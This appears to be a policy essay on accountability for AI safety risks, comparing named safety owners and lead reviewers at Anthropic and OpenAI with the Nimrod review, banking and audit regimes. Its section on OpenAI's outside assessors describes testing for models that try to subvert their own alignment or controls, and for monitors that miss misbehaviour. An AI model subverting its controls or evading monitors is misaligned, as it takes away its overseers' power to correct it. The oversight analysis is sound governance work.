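A chief science officer fits the ownership role well but could not hold the monitoring one. Anthropic's officer does some of both, approving deployments as an owner would and overseeing compliance, interpreting the rules and receiving complaints as a monitor would. Anthropic has signed the Code, and GovAI mentions that the company has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so other people may hold the Code's roles there. If so, it would help if the Responsible Scaling Policy explained how those people relate to the officer. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

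Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, made the most developed proposal for the assurance role in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, which he first circulated in 2023. The internal audit team would report to the board, usually through the audit committee, and be independent of senior management. Schuett argued that it could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that internal audit slows things down, that management can capture it, and that it needs people who can recognise a bad practice in a new field.

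The last drawback is serious for questions like whether a test measures the ability to build a weapon, but much less serious for questions like containment. An auditor who read that Anthropic's cyber tests ran without internet access could have asked who had last confirmed this and requested a copy of the record. The auditor would not have needed to understand the model to notice that nobody had an answer. Many of the gaps that mutual reliance leaves are probably this mundane.

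Anthropic has already committed to regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy and to a third-party review about once a year. The third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. The policy does not specify who carries out the internal reviews or whether the reviewers report to the board. Anthropic's planned public offering may not change that. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that it has applied to list on Nasdaq, which, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require companies to have an internal audit function.

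The board has a safety and risk committee to receive an auditor's report. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names its current members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The White House Accord also provides for a board committee. Narasimhan and Liddell have experience of large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so a team that can look things up for them would be particularly useful.

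### Whether a single owner helps

The most obvious objection is the conflict of interest. Both of Anthropic's officers have been co-founders and senior technical executives of a company with an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard. External reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there, but these restrictions don't apply to the officer, who helps make the decision.

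A chief science officer who is also a co-founder has some advantages as the named safety owner. The officer learns about new capabilities early, understands the evidence, and is harder to push out than a hired risk manager. When the share sale is complete, the seven co-founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so a co-founder's objection carries weight. But this weight comes from belonging to the group that runs the company. The Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, will elect most of the directors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the officer belongs to a group that can help overrule the Trust, which is one of the officer's supervisors.

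It is better to separate responsibility for a risk from the job of checking it, as the EU Code does. Someone who runs research should be responsible for the risks it creates, because that person can change the work. Someone else, who understands the evidence and can go directly to the board, should check how those risks are handled. The developer has to pay a senior salary for this, and there will be some arguments, but it no longer needs to find one person who is both deeply involved in the research and independent of it, which is probably impossible.

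Another objection is that someone with a safety title but no power to stop anything becomes a scapegoat for decisions that others made. This could happen to xAI's risk owners, or to the head of any committee that only gives advice. But written advice has some force even without a veto, because a chief executive who overrides it has to explain why if things go wrong. That works only if the warning reaches people the chief executive doesn't control. OpenAI's board can ask for such material. Anthropic's board receives internal criticism routinely, which is better because directors don't need to know that there is something to ask for.

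Anthropic could settle most of this with two sentences in its policy. One would hold a release if either the chief executive or the officer refused it, and the other would require the officer's objection to go to the board and the Trust before anybody overrode it. This would cause some delay in the rare cases when the chief executive and the officer disagree, which is when a delay is most useful.

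The objection closest to mutual reliance is that naming one owner lets everyone else relax. Whether this makes a problem less likely to be raised depends on how reliable the owner is. Suppose that nobody owns a problem and three colleagues each have a 30% chance of raising it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the company then names an owner, each colleague's chance might fall to 10%. With an owner who catches the problem 80% of the time, the total chance is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9³, or about 85%. With a busy owner who catches it 50% of the time, the total is about 64%, slightly lower than with no owner.

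The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a part-time owner is a risk. A chief science officer who also runs a research programme may not have the time to catch much, yet the title could still reassure everyone else. Anthropic's wide circulation of the unredacted report works against this risk, since it keeps many employees involved after the officer has signed. The results of naming one person in industries with longer records are a better guide than an invented example.

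A narrower job also leaves an owner less room to be too busy to do it or vague about whether it was done. "Implementing the policy" is too broad for anyone to tell whether the officer has done it on a given day. Confirming before each run that the contractor's environment has no internet access takes an hour, and anyone can see whether it happened. The EU Code already calls for executives to delegate responsibility for parts of their risk to operational managers. Anthropic could do the same with containment by naming a person for each contractor's environment and making the officer accountable for whether every environment has one.

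## What naming one accountable person achieved in other industries

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression system. The danger had built up through design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

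Three organisations finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the RAF lost Nimrod XV230. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined their work for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open.

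The customer, the Ministry of Defence's project team for the Nimrod, gave the task to a fairly junior person with little supervision and accepted BAE's reports without reading them carefully. The team then judged the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fatal one "Tolerable".

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, so it should have caught the mistakes of the other two. It never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

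BAE, the project team and QinetiQ could each have felt that the others would catch any mistakes. BAE had a customer and an adviser who could object if something was missing. The project team had the manufacturer's expertise and QinetiQ's signature, and Haddon-Cave wrote that it had "outsourced its thinking". QinetiQ was looking at the work of the company that knew the aircraft best. All three also assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

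Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base helped to write its safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave held eight managers primarily responsible for the failures in the Nimrod safety case, including BAE's chief airworthiness engineer and the project team's safety manager. Their jobs were to produce, buy or review the safety case, and none of them commanded the crews whose lives depended on it. The ministry was also cutting costs by 20% over five years, and Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists among the review's main concerns that managing airworthiness had become a part-time duty.

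### Duty Holders

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new structure of Duty Holders, and set up an independent regulator in April 2010, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). A Duty Holder is a named individual who owes a personal duty of care to the people under their command and to anyone else the flying may affect. Under the MOD's *Definitions*, a Duty Holder is legally accountable for the safe operation of the systems in their area. They must show that the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which roughly means that the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit.

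Military Duty Holders sit at three levels, from the commander in charge of the flying up to the head of the service. A commander who cannot get a risk low enough either takes it, with the evidence, to the level above or stops the flying. The main difference from the Nimrod arrangement is that the person who answers for the risk now also runs the activity, so a bad safety case is their problem as well as the contractor's.

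The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1022* requires each Duty Holder to appoint an experienced Senior Operator to give independent oversight of air safety. The EU Code similarly separates the executive who owns a risk from the one who monitors it.

The effect of Duty Holders on safety is hard to measure, because there is no comparable British force without them and fatal accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of before and after. One later case is mildly encouraging. In 2016 a routine inspection found serious wiring faults in the RAF's Sentry radar aircraft, another ageing type, and the whole fleet of six stopped flying while engineers repaired it. The faults had developed under the new system, which counts against it, but the fleet stopped flying before any of the aircraft caught fire. In 2004, by contrast, a burst hot-air duct on another Nimrod had not led anyone to deal with the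 danger.

### Nuclear operators, bankers and building owners

Nuclear safety rules assign responsibility to an organisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) gives prime responsibility for safety to whoever runs the facility that creates the radiation risk, normally the company that holds the licence. Designers, contractors and the regulator have duties too, but the licensee cannot delegate its own. A power company that hires a firm to analyse its reactor must still understand the analysis well enough to defend it. On the same principle, an AI developer that hired a contractor to run its cyber tests would still be responsible for containing them.

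A clear rule about who is responsible is not enough if nobody enforces it. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japanese law made nuclear operators responsible for protecting their plants from tsunamis, but the people who should have enforced this did not. The Japanese parliament's investigation (2012) blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO.

UK banking regulators chose to name individuals. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Its report argued for individual responsibility because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers Regime followed in 2016 for banks and was fully extended to insurers in 2018.

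Under the regime, a regulator has to approve each senior manager, who then holds a written statement of responsibilities. The firm also keeps a map of who is responsible for what, which makes it easier to spot a job that nobody has. Certain responsibilities, including the firm's approach to outsourcing, must always belong to someone. When something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager personally if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

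The outsourcing rule would have mattered most for the 2026 test breaches. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have had to name one executive responsible for its use of contractors such as Irregular. An executive who expects to have to prove that they took reasonable steps has a strong reason to ask for a record of the isolation test, though the rule would not have guaranteed that anyone ran one.

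The building regime was a response to the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. Judith Hackitt's review for the government found that no single person or organisation was responsible for coordinating fire safety while people lived in a building, according to Fellows Consultants' *Building Safety (Part 3)*. The Building Safety Act 2022 therefore created accountable persons for high-rise residential buildings in England. These are usually the owners, or whoever has to repair the shared parts, and they must assess and manage the risks of fire spreading and of structural collapse.

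The name is a little misleading, because an accountable person can be a company and a building can have several. If there are several, one is the principal accountable person, who registers the building and prepares its safety case report. The Bill would also have required a building safety manager to run the building day to day, but Parliament dropped this before it became law. According to Out-Law, a law firm's news service, Hackitt had wanted both roles, with criminal penalties for an owner who failed in the duty. The Act does include criminal offences. It is too early to tell whether the arrangement makes residents safer, and the law probably deters a shell company that owns a tower less than it would deter a person.

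### Effort and judgement in experiments

Part of the case for naming people rests on experiments about effort. In 1979 Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins had blindfolded students wearing headphones shout as loudly as they could. Students who believed one other person was shouting with them reached 82% of the volume they managed alone, and those who believed five others were shouting reached 74%. They were in fact shouting by themselves, so poor coordination could not explain the drop.

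Williams, Harkins and Latané then tested the cause in *Identifiability as a Deterrent to Social Loafing* (1981). When students believed that the experimenters could measure each person's noise even within a group, they no longer made less noise in groups. In a second experiment, students who thought their own output was always measurable shouted loudly whatever the size of the group, while those who thought it was never measurable made less noise throughout, even alone. People slacked mainly because they thought nobody could tell, rather than because they were in a group.

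This supports naming people, but the experimenters made every participant identifiable, whereas a company that names one accountable owner leaves everyone else as anonymous as before. A record naming the reviewer who checked each item would be closer to the experiment and would give the owner's colleagues a reason to keep working too.

In shouting, more effort always gives a better result, but a safety reviewer can work very hard on the wrong question. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of research on judgement by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to learn, before they form a judgement, that they will answer for it to an audience whose opinion they don't know. That audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how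 people reached the judgement than about a particular outcome.

When these conditions fail, accountability can make judgement worse. People who know what their audience wants tend to agree with it. People who have already committed to a decision put their effort into defending it, and their written defence can look like careful reasoning. Accountability also strengthens some biases, because people who expect questions try to use all the information they have, even when it is irrelevant.

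Of these conditions, the most worrying for a safety owner at an AI developer is that the owner must not know the audience's opinion in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides jointly with the chief executive, and the officer probably knows the chief executive's view on a release well before the risk report is ready. The board is a better audience in this respect, but only if it asks its questions while the decision is still open.

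### Auditors who sign their names

Auditing offers a test outside the laboratory, since several countries have required the engagement partner, the person who leads an audit, to sign the report personally. In the UK, the report carried the firm's signature until this rule took effect for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008.

*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared UK companies before and after the signature requirement. Abnormal accruals fell. These are the parts of reported profit that depend on accounting judgements and look out of line with the company's business, so researchers treat them as a sign of manipulation. Companies also became less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target, and auditors issued more qualified opinions, which approve the accounts except for a stated matter. Audit fees rose significantly.

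The higher fees fit the explanation that partners who sign their names have their teams do more work. Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* reproduces a passage in which Carcello and Li suggested this. But the rule came in during the middle of the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. To address this, Carcello and Li matched the UK companies with similar ones in the US and elsewhere in Europe, and their results generally held up. The matching helps a lot, although the crisis did not affect every country's auditors in the same way.

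However, *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial change on several measures of audit quality after the Netherlands introduced partner signatures. The study used the UK as the comparison because it had not yet adopted the rule. In the US, audit firms have had to disclose the partner's name since 2017, but the partner need not sign. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) found little evidence that the US rule changed audit quality or fees.

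A signature may add something, but probably not much by itself. Audit partners already led the work, decided the opinion and answered to their firms and to regulators, so signing mostly made their role public. AI developers start with much less individual accountability, and these studies may therefore understate what a well-designed role would do for them. The studies are better evidence against printing a name on a safety report and changing nothing else.

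### What the bank regulators found

The *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) is the fullest official assessment of a regime for naming accountable individuals. It was published by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The authority surveyed a balanced sample of 140 firms, and about 120 answered. In the survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms reported that the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of the authority's own supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

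These numbers should be discounted heavily, because a bank has little to gain from telling its regulator that the regulator's main reform failed. The authority itself urged caution for this reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 regulated firms. Sample size is a smaller problem than this bias, since a balanced sample of 120 can be quite informative if people answer honestly, and a survey of all 1,500 would have had the same bias.

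A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more useful because it asked employees about their bosses. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. There was no comparison group and the mix of staff in the survey changed, so the regime may not have caused the rise.

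The records of enforcement are thin:

- In about four and a half years, firms reported 16 senior managers to the authority for breaches of its conduct rules. There were about 7,850 senior posts. The authority called the number of reports modest, which could mean that managers behaved well or that firms didn't report them.
- The authority had never formally rejected a candidate. In the year to September 2020 it received 1,360 applications, and firms withdrew 98. Some of these were presumably candidates who would have failed.
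- Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018, but the data did not confirm that the regime had added anything to older rules on pay.
- The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, had opened 34 investigations and won one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years of SMCR* (2020).

MoneyAge's comparison of the single fine with almost 50,000 regulated firms is unfair, because about 48,000 of them joined only in December 2019. The fine was presumably the £642,430 that Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid in 2018 after he tried to identify a whistleblower. The case did at least target someone at the very top, over a matter that a bank would rather have settled quietly.

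If the regime has worked, it has worked mostly without punishment. After important meetings, supervisors increasingly wrote to banks asking which senior manager would deal with a particular risk. Firms described better handovers when senior staff changed jobs and a clearer division of work on their boards. These routine improvements address the kind of gap that mutual reliance leaves. The British government wants to keep the regime, although HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) proposes to make it less burdensome.

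### What made naming work, and what AI developers lack

The accountable person's authority seems to matter most. A Duty Holder can stop the flying, and an audit partner can refuse to approve the accounts. At AI developers, that authority mostly lies with executives who also have products to ship. This conflict doesn't rule them out, since a Duty Holder is also a commander with missions to fly. But the Duty Holder has an independent overseer, superiors to whom they must refer unacceptable risks, and a personal legal duty if somebody dies.

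The task also has to be specific enough for somebody to notice that it has not been done. Banks write down every senior manager's responsibilities and can compare the statements to find what is missing. AI developers mostly describe what a committee reviews or who approves a launch, and as far as their published frameworks show, none has a similar map of responsibilities. A blank beside "isolation of outside cyber tests" on such a map would have been embarrassing enough for somebody to fill it in. This is the easiest condition to meet, because a developer could draw up a map in a few weeks without waiting for any law.

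Large AI developers have money, which the Ministry of Defence was trying to save, and staff who understand the evidence, but time is scarcer. The Nimrod review warned against treating safety as one duty among several, so an owner needs a deputy or a small staff whose only job is to check. Senior Operators do this for Duty Holders.

The missing condition is a regulator that knows who the owner is. In the US, the UK and the EU, no public body approves the people who hold these jobs at AI developers, or can ask one of them to prove that they took reasonable steps and penalise them if they did not. A developer can give its owner authority, time and a precise task, but it cannot credibly promise to punish its own chief executive. A board can partly fill this gap by asking who is responsible for each serious risk and questioning that person, and the bank supervisors' experience suggests that such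 questions achieve more than the rare fine. But bankers answered those questions knowing that a fine was possible, and Fukushima shows that oversight can fail when the people asking don't really want to know the answers.

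## One lead reviewer or divided responsibility

An accountable owner answers for a decision inside the developer. When several outside reviewers each examine part of the same system, someone must also answer for their combined findings. Financial auditors have long faced this problem, because a large company may own hundreds of subsidiaries and one accounting firm rarely examines them all. International standards make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including other firms' work. US standards also let the lead auditor disclose which part another firm examined and take responsibility only for the rest.

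### Answering for the whole group

The international rules are in *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised), Special Considerations*, usually called ISA 600, from the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards. The UK's accounting regulator, the FRC, publishes its own edition, *ISA (UK) 600* (2025), which has applied in its revised form to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2023.

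The standard calls the lead firm the group auditor, and the firms that examine subsidiaries or other parts the component auditors. The group auditor's work goes roughly like this:

1. Before taking the job, the partner in charge decides whether the team can expect to get enough evidence about the whole group, including the parts that other firms will examine.
2. The team works out where a serious error in the combined accounts is most likely, and from this decides which parts need work and what kind.
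3. It checks that each component auditor is competent and independent and will cooperate.
4. It gives the component auditors a lower tolerance for error than it uses for the group, because small errors in several subsidiaries can add up to a large one.
5. It directs and supervises their work and reviews the results, most closely where the risk is highest.
6. It tests how the company combined the subsidiaries' accounts.
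7. It signs one opinion, and normally may not mention the component auditors in it. If the law requires a mention, the report has to explain that the group auditor's responsibility is no smaller as a result.

The ban on mentioning other firms hides who did the work, but it also keeps the group auditor from blaming another firm when something goes wrong. This gives the partner a strong reason to check other firms' work carefully. A group auditor who can't get enough evidence about a subsidiary has to say so in the opinion.

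### Naming the other firm

In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its usual rule also requires the lead auditor to supervise the other auditors. The PCAOB tightened this rule in June 2022, after companies' global operations had given other firms a bigger part in audits. According to CAQ (2024), a US body that represents audit firms, the changes took effect for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024.

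The regulator kept an alternative, though CPA Practice Advisor (2022) describes it as uncommon. Under PCAOB's *AS 1206*, a lead auditor can divide responsibility with another firm and not supervise its work. The lead auditor still has several things to do:

1. It tells the other firm in writing that it plans to divide responsibility.
2. It gets a written statement that the other firm is independent and licensed.
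3. It makes enquiries to satisfy itself that the firm knows the relevant accounting and auditing rules. The firm must also state that it followed the US auditing standards, and it must be registered with the regulator if its part is substantial.
4. It makes sure, together with the other firm, that somebody tests how the company combined the accounts, including transactions between subsidiaries.
5. It names the other firm in its report and gives the size of that firm's share, for example as a percentage of total assets and revenue. In the regulator's sample wording, the lead's opinion on that share is "based solely on the report of" the other firm.

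If the lead auditor doubts the other firm's qualifications or work, it can't divide responsibility and must instead examine that part itself, qualify its opinion, decline to give one, or resign. If the other firm's opinion contains a reservation, the lead must mention it unless it is clearly trivial. Under the regulator's rules on planning, a firm ordinarily can't lead if the firms it refers to examined more than half of the company's assets or revenue.

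AU-C 600, the equivalent standard for unlisted US companies, gives auditors the same choice. It also requires that the other firm's report not be restricted to particular readers, which makes sense because a public audit opinion can't rest on a report that the public may not use.

PCAOB's *AS 1205*, the standard that AS 1206 replaced, explained that naming a second firm only shows who was responsible for what and isn't a qualification, though a reader might take it as a warning. Readers learn who did the work, but they still have to judge how much they trust a firm they may never have heard of.

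### Parmalat

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America said that an account supposedly holding €3.95 billion did not exist. The account was on the books of Bonlat, a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands.

Grant Thornton's Italian firm had audited the group for most of the 1990s. Italian law made listed companies change their auditor after nine years, so Deloitte's Italian firm took over the group audit in 1999. Grant Thornton kept auditing some subsidiaries, including Bonlat. Deloitte relied on Grant Thornton's work there and disclosed in its reports that other auditors had examined part of the group.

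Grant Thornton asked Bank of America to confirm Bonlat's cash balance, but the request reportedly went through Parmalat's own mail, and Parmalat's staff forged the reply on a copy of the bank's letterhead. A single letter that Deloitte wrote and posted itself would probably have exposed the fraud, but checking that balance was Grant Thornton's job.

Parmalat's managers also knew where the boundary between the two auditors' work was. They could put the false assets in companies that the lead auditor didn't examine, and they had some say over which companies those were. Divided responsibility is therefore more dangerous when the company under review has something to hide, because a fixed boundary is easy to plan around.

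A group auditor working under ISA 600 might still have missed it. Grant Thornton's file contained what looked like a real confirmation, so a reviewer who only read the file would have seen nothing wrong. The rule helps if it makes the lead auditor repeat the most important checks. Deloitte's own work supports this. In autumn 2003 it refused to approve the value Parmalat gave to its investment in Epicurum, another Cayman entity, and its refusal helped bring on the collapse.

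Deloitte had divided responsibility for the audit, but it still paid $149 million in 2007 to settle Parmalat's claims. A 2006 European Union directive, passed partly in response to scandals like this one, made the group auditor fully responsible for the opinion on the combined accounts.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject.

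- Apollo Research will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives it six staff and four months. It will test four claims by OpenAI: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would give it away. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.
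- Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. It will monitor training runs and help OpenAI to debug them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms it is supplementation, so it adds expertise and may not add a second opinion.
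- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed in October. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors, the systems that watch models for bad behaviour.
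- Transluce will assess the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks from early December, a handful of models and a selection of the tests. The two organisations intend to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The table shows how these remits overlap. "Possibly" means that the subject falls within a remit that OpenAI described only in general terms.

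| Subject | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether training rewards bad behaviour | Subversion only | Possibly | Not directly | No |
| Bad behaviour during training | Subversion only | Possibly | The largest run | Reads some transcripts |
| Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Runs its own tests for subversion | No | Looks for failures they missed in one run | Yes, for selected tests |
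| Behaviour during internal use | Subversion only | No | No | No |
| Whether monitors would catch bad behaviour | Whether reasoning reveals subversion | No | Planned | No |
| Dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities | No | No | No | No |
| Isolation of test environments | No | No | No | No |
| Whether the overall risk is acceptable | No | No | No | Reads safety case documents |

OpenAI chose alignment and safeguards for this phase, so the empty rows are partly deliberate. Testing institutes cover some of the gap on capabilities. OpenAI has worked with CAISI on cyber, chemical and biological tests for more than a year. Nobody in the table is responsible for reviewing the isolation of test environments, which failed in the breaches involving Irregular.

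Alignment coverage is better than it was for o3 in 2025, when only one outside body tested for scheming. But two assessors in the same row provide a second opinion only if they study the same model. METR's remit covers one training run, Apollo's covers the models it agreed with OpenAI, and Transluce's covers a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. These may overlap a lot or hardly at all, and the remits are not specific enough to tell.

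The assessors also work under different terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow and only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and it expects to deepen the arrangements.

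### Who answers for the combined conclusion

Judging by their remits, none of the four assessors does a group auditor's job. OpenAI has taken on the planning part of it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. OpenAI then chose the assessors and agreed a subject with each. In a group audit, an outside firm both plans the work and signs the opinion.

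The most worrying gaps are between the reviewers' remits. Apollo will assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and much of its evidence will come from OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. METR plans to test monitors. If Apollo reports that it found no attempts, and METR then finds in the spring that a monitor misses a third of bad behaviour, both reports could be accurate, but Apollo's conclusion would be much weaker. Somebody who reads both carefully might notice this, but nobody is assigned to compare them.

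Auditors have the same problem with transactions between subsidiaries, which can look fine in each subsidiary's accounts but wrong in the combined accounts. So even a US lead auditor who divides responsibility must make sure that somebody tests the combination. This is a lead reviewer's minimum duty, and nobody has it in the OpenAI arrangement.

Small chances of error also add up across assessors. If each of four assessors has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing its subject, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Each could reasonably call its own result reassuring, but that 19% is the risk for a developer that needs all four to be right. Group auditors allow for this by lowering the tolerance for each part, but without a lead reviewer, nobody sets the four tolerances together.

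Copying the US method wouldn't work yet either, because it depends on both firms following the same auditing standards, and OpenAI says there are none for this kind of work. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which is a start, but that standard doesn't settle how much testing is enough. The lead would also need to state the size of each share. Auditors can use a percentage of assets, but "one training run" means little to a reader who doesn't know how many runs there were or how much of the risk came from the others. A lead reviewer could instead list the claims that the developer's case depends on and name who tested each one, on which model and until what date.

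Anthropic will face the same question, since its Responsible Scaling Policy also lets outside reviewers split a risk report between them. It has the advantage that the risk report is already a single document, so it is easy to see whether every chapter has a reviewer. But the chapters depend on one another, so somebody still has to read them together.

### Four candidates for the lead

The lead could be the developer, one of the outside evaluators, a testing institute or a regulator. The table lists what each would need in order to do the job properly.

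| Candidate | Access | Competence | Liability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, through its safety case | Already has everything | Strongest on its own systems | Penalties for a misleading safety case | Cannot have it |
| One outside evaluator | Other reviewers' full findings and the right to order more tests | Staff who can judge work outside their speciality | A written duty of care, with insurance | Funding and access that the developer cannot withdraw after a bad result |
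| Testing institute | A legal right to replace voluntary agreements | More expertise in alignment and company procedures | Somebody who must answer to the legislature, since lawsuits against governments are hard | Protection from political pressure |
| Regulator | Power to demand records and interviews | Technical staff that it would have to hire away from industry | Courts that can review its decisions | Protection from capture by the companies |

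OpenAI says the embedded assessments complement its safety cases, so the developer is already the lead by default. It knows the most about how the parts fit together and should combine them. It can also face consequences. ITPro reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. But a safety case is like a company's combined accounts. Management prepares those accounts, and the group auditor gives a separate opinion on them. BAE also wrote a safety case for the Nimrod, and the problem was that nobody else read it properly.

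An outside evaluator is the closest match to a group auditor. METR looks like the strongest of the four at OpenAI, because it has already investigated the company's agents and tested its monitors. But the Hugging Face investigation shows that METR would have to grow considerably. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and one researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. A lead reviewer needs to read other people's work closely, and six days wouldn't be enough to review one assessor's work that way, let alone the work of three.

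Liability is the hardest condition for a nonprofit to meet. Deloitte could pay $149 million and stay in business, but a similar judgement would probably close a small research organisation. A sensible duty would therefore cover only negligence in the lead's own checks and false statements about who examined what, with liability capped at a level insurers would accept. The lead would be much less exposed than an audit firm but would still have a reason to ask for evidence.

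Testing institutes don't depend on developers for money, and some of their staff can see secret intelligence about weapons, so they are probably better placed to lead on dangerous capabilities than anyone else outside the companies. They are weaker on the internal decisions and procedures that a combined conclusion also has to cover. Their agreements with OpenAI are voluntary, so an institute that published a harsh verdict might get less access the next time. If the British and American institutes had both tested a model, it is also unclear which would lead.

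A regulator could compel a company to open its records, which none of the others can do. But financial regulators normally don't audit companies themselves. The PCAOB sets rules for audit firms, inspects their work and punishes firms that break the rules, which lets a fairly small body oversee thousands of audits. A regulator that wrote the combined opinion on each frontier model would also find it hard to admit later that an opinion was wrong. It would do more good by approving lead reviewers and inspecting a sample of their work.

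The best arrangement is for the developer to write the safety case, one lead outside evaluator to take responsibility for an opinion on the whole case, a testing institute to examine dangerous capabilities, and a regulator to check that evaluator. Until such a regulator exists, a board committee could appoint the lead evaluator. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will already receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so it could request the same from the other three assessors and ask one of the four to compare all the findings. This would take perhaps a few weeks and require no new law.

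### Whether one lead is a single point of failure

One objection to having a lead reviewer is that it brings back the problem layered review was supposed to solve. If everyone trusts the lead and the lead is wrong, several good reviews are wasted. Auditing gives this objection some support. In *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors*, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission described continuing shortcomings in how lead auditors plan, supervise and evaluate the work of others. Some had used unregistered affiliated firms for a substantial part of an audit, even though registration is among the easiest things to check.

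The effect of appointing a lead reviewer depends on whether the lead's conclusions replace the other reviewers' conclusions or add to them. Suppose a specialist catches a flaw 80% of the time, and a lead who checks the work catches a quarter of the flaws the specialist missed. If both can report, the chance that at least one of them reports the flaw is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 85%. If only the lead can report, and the lead wrongly dismisses one in ten of the specialist's findings, the chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 77%, which is lower than the 80% chance with no lead.

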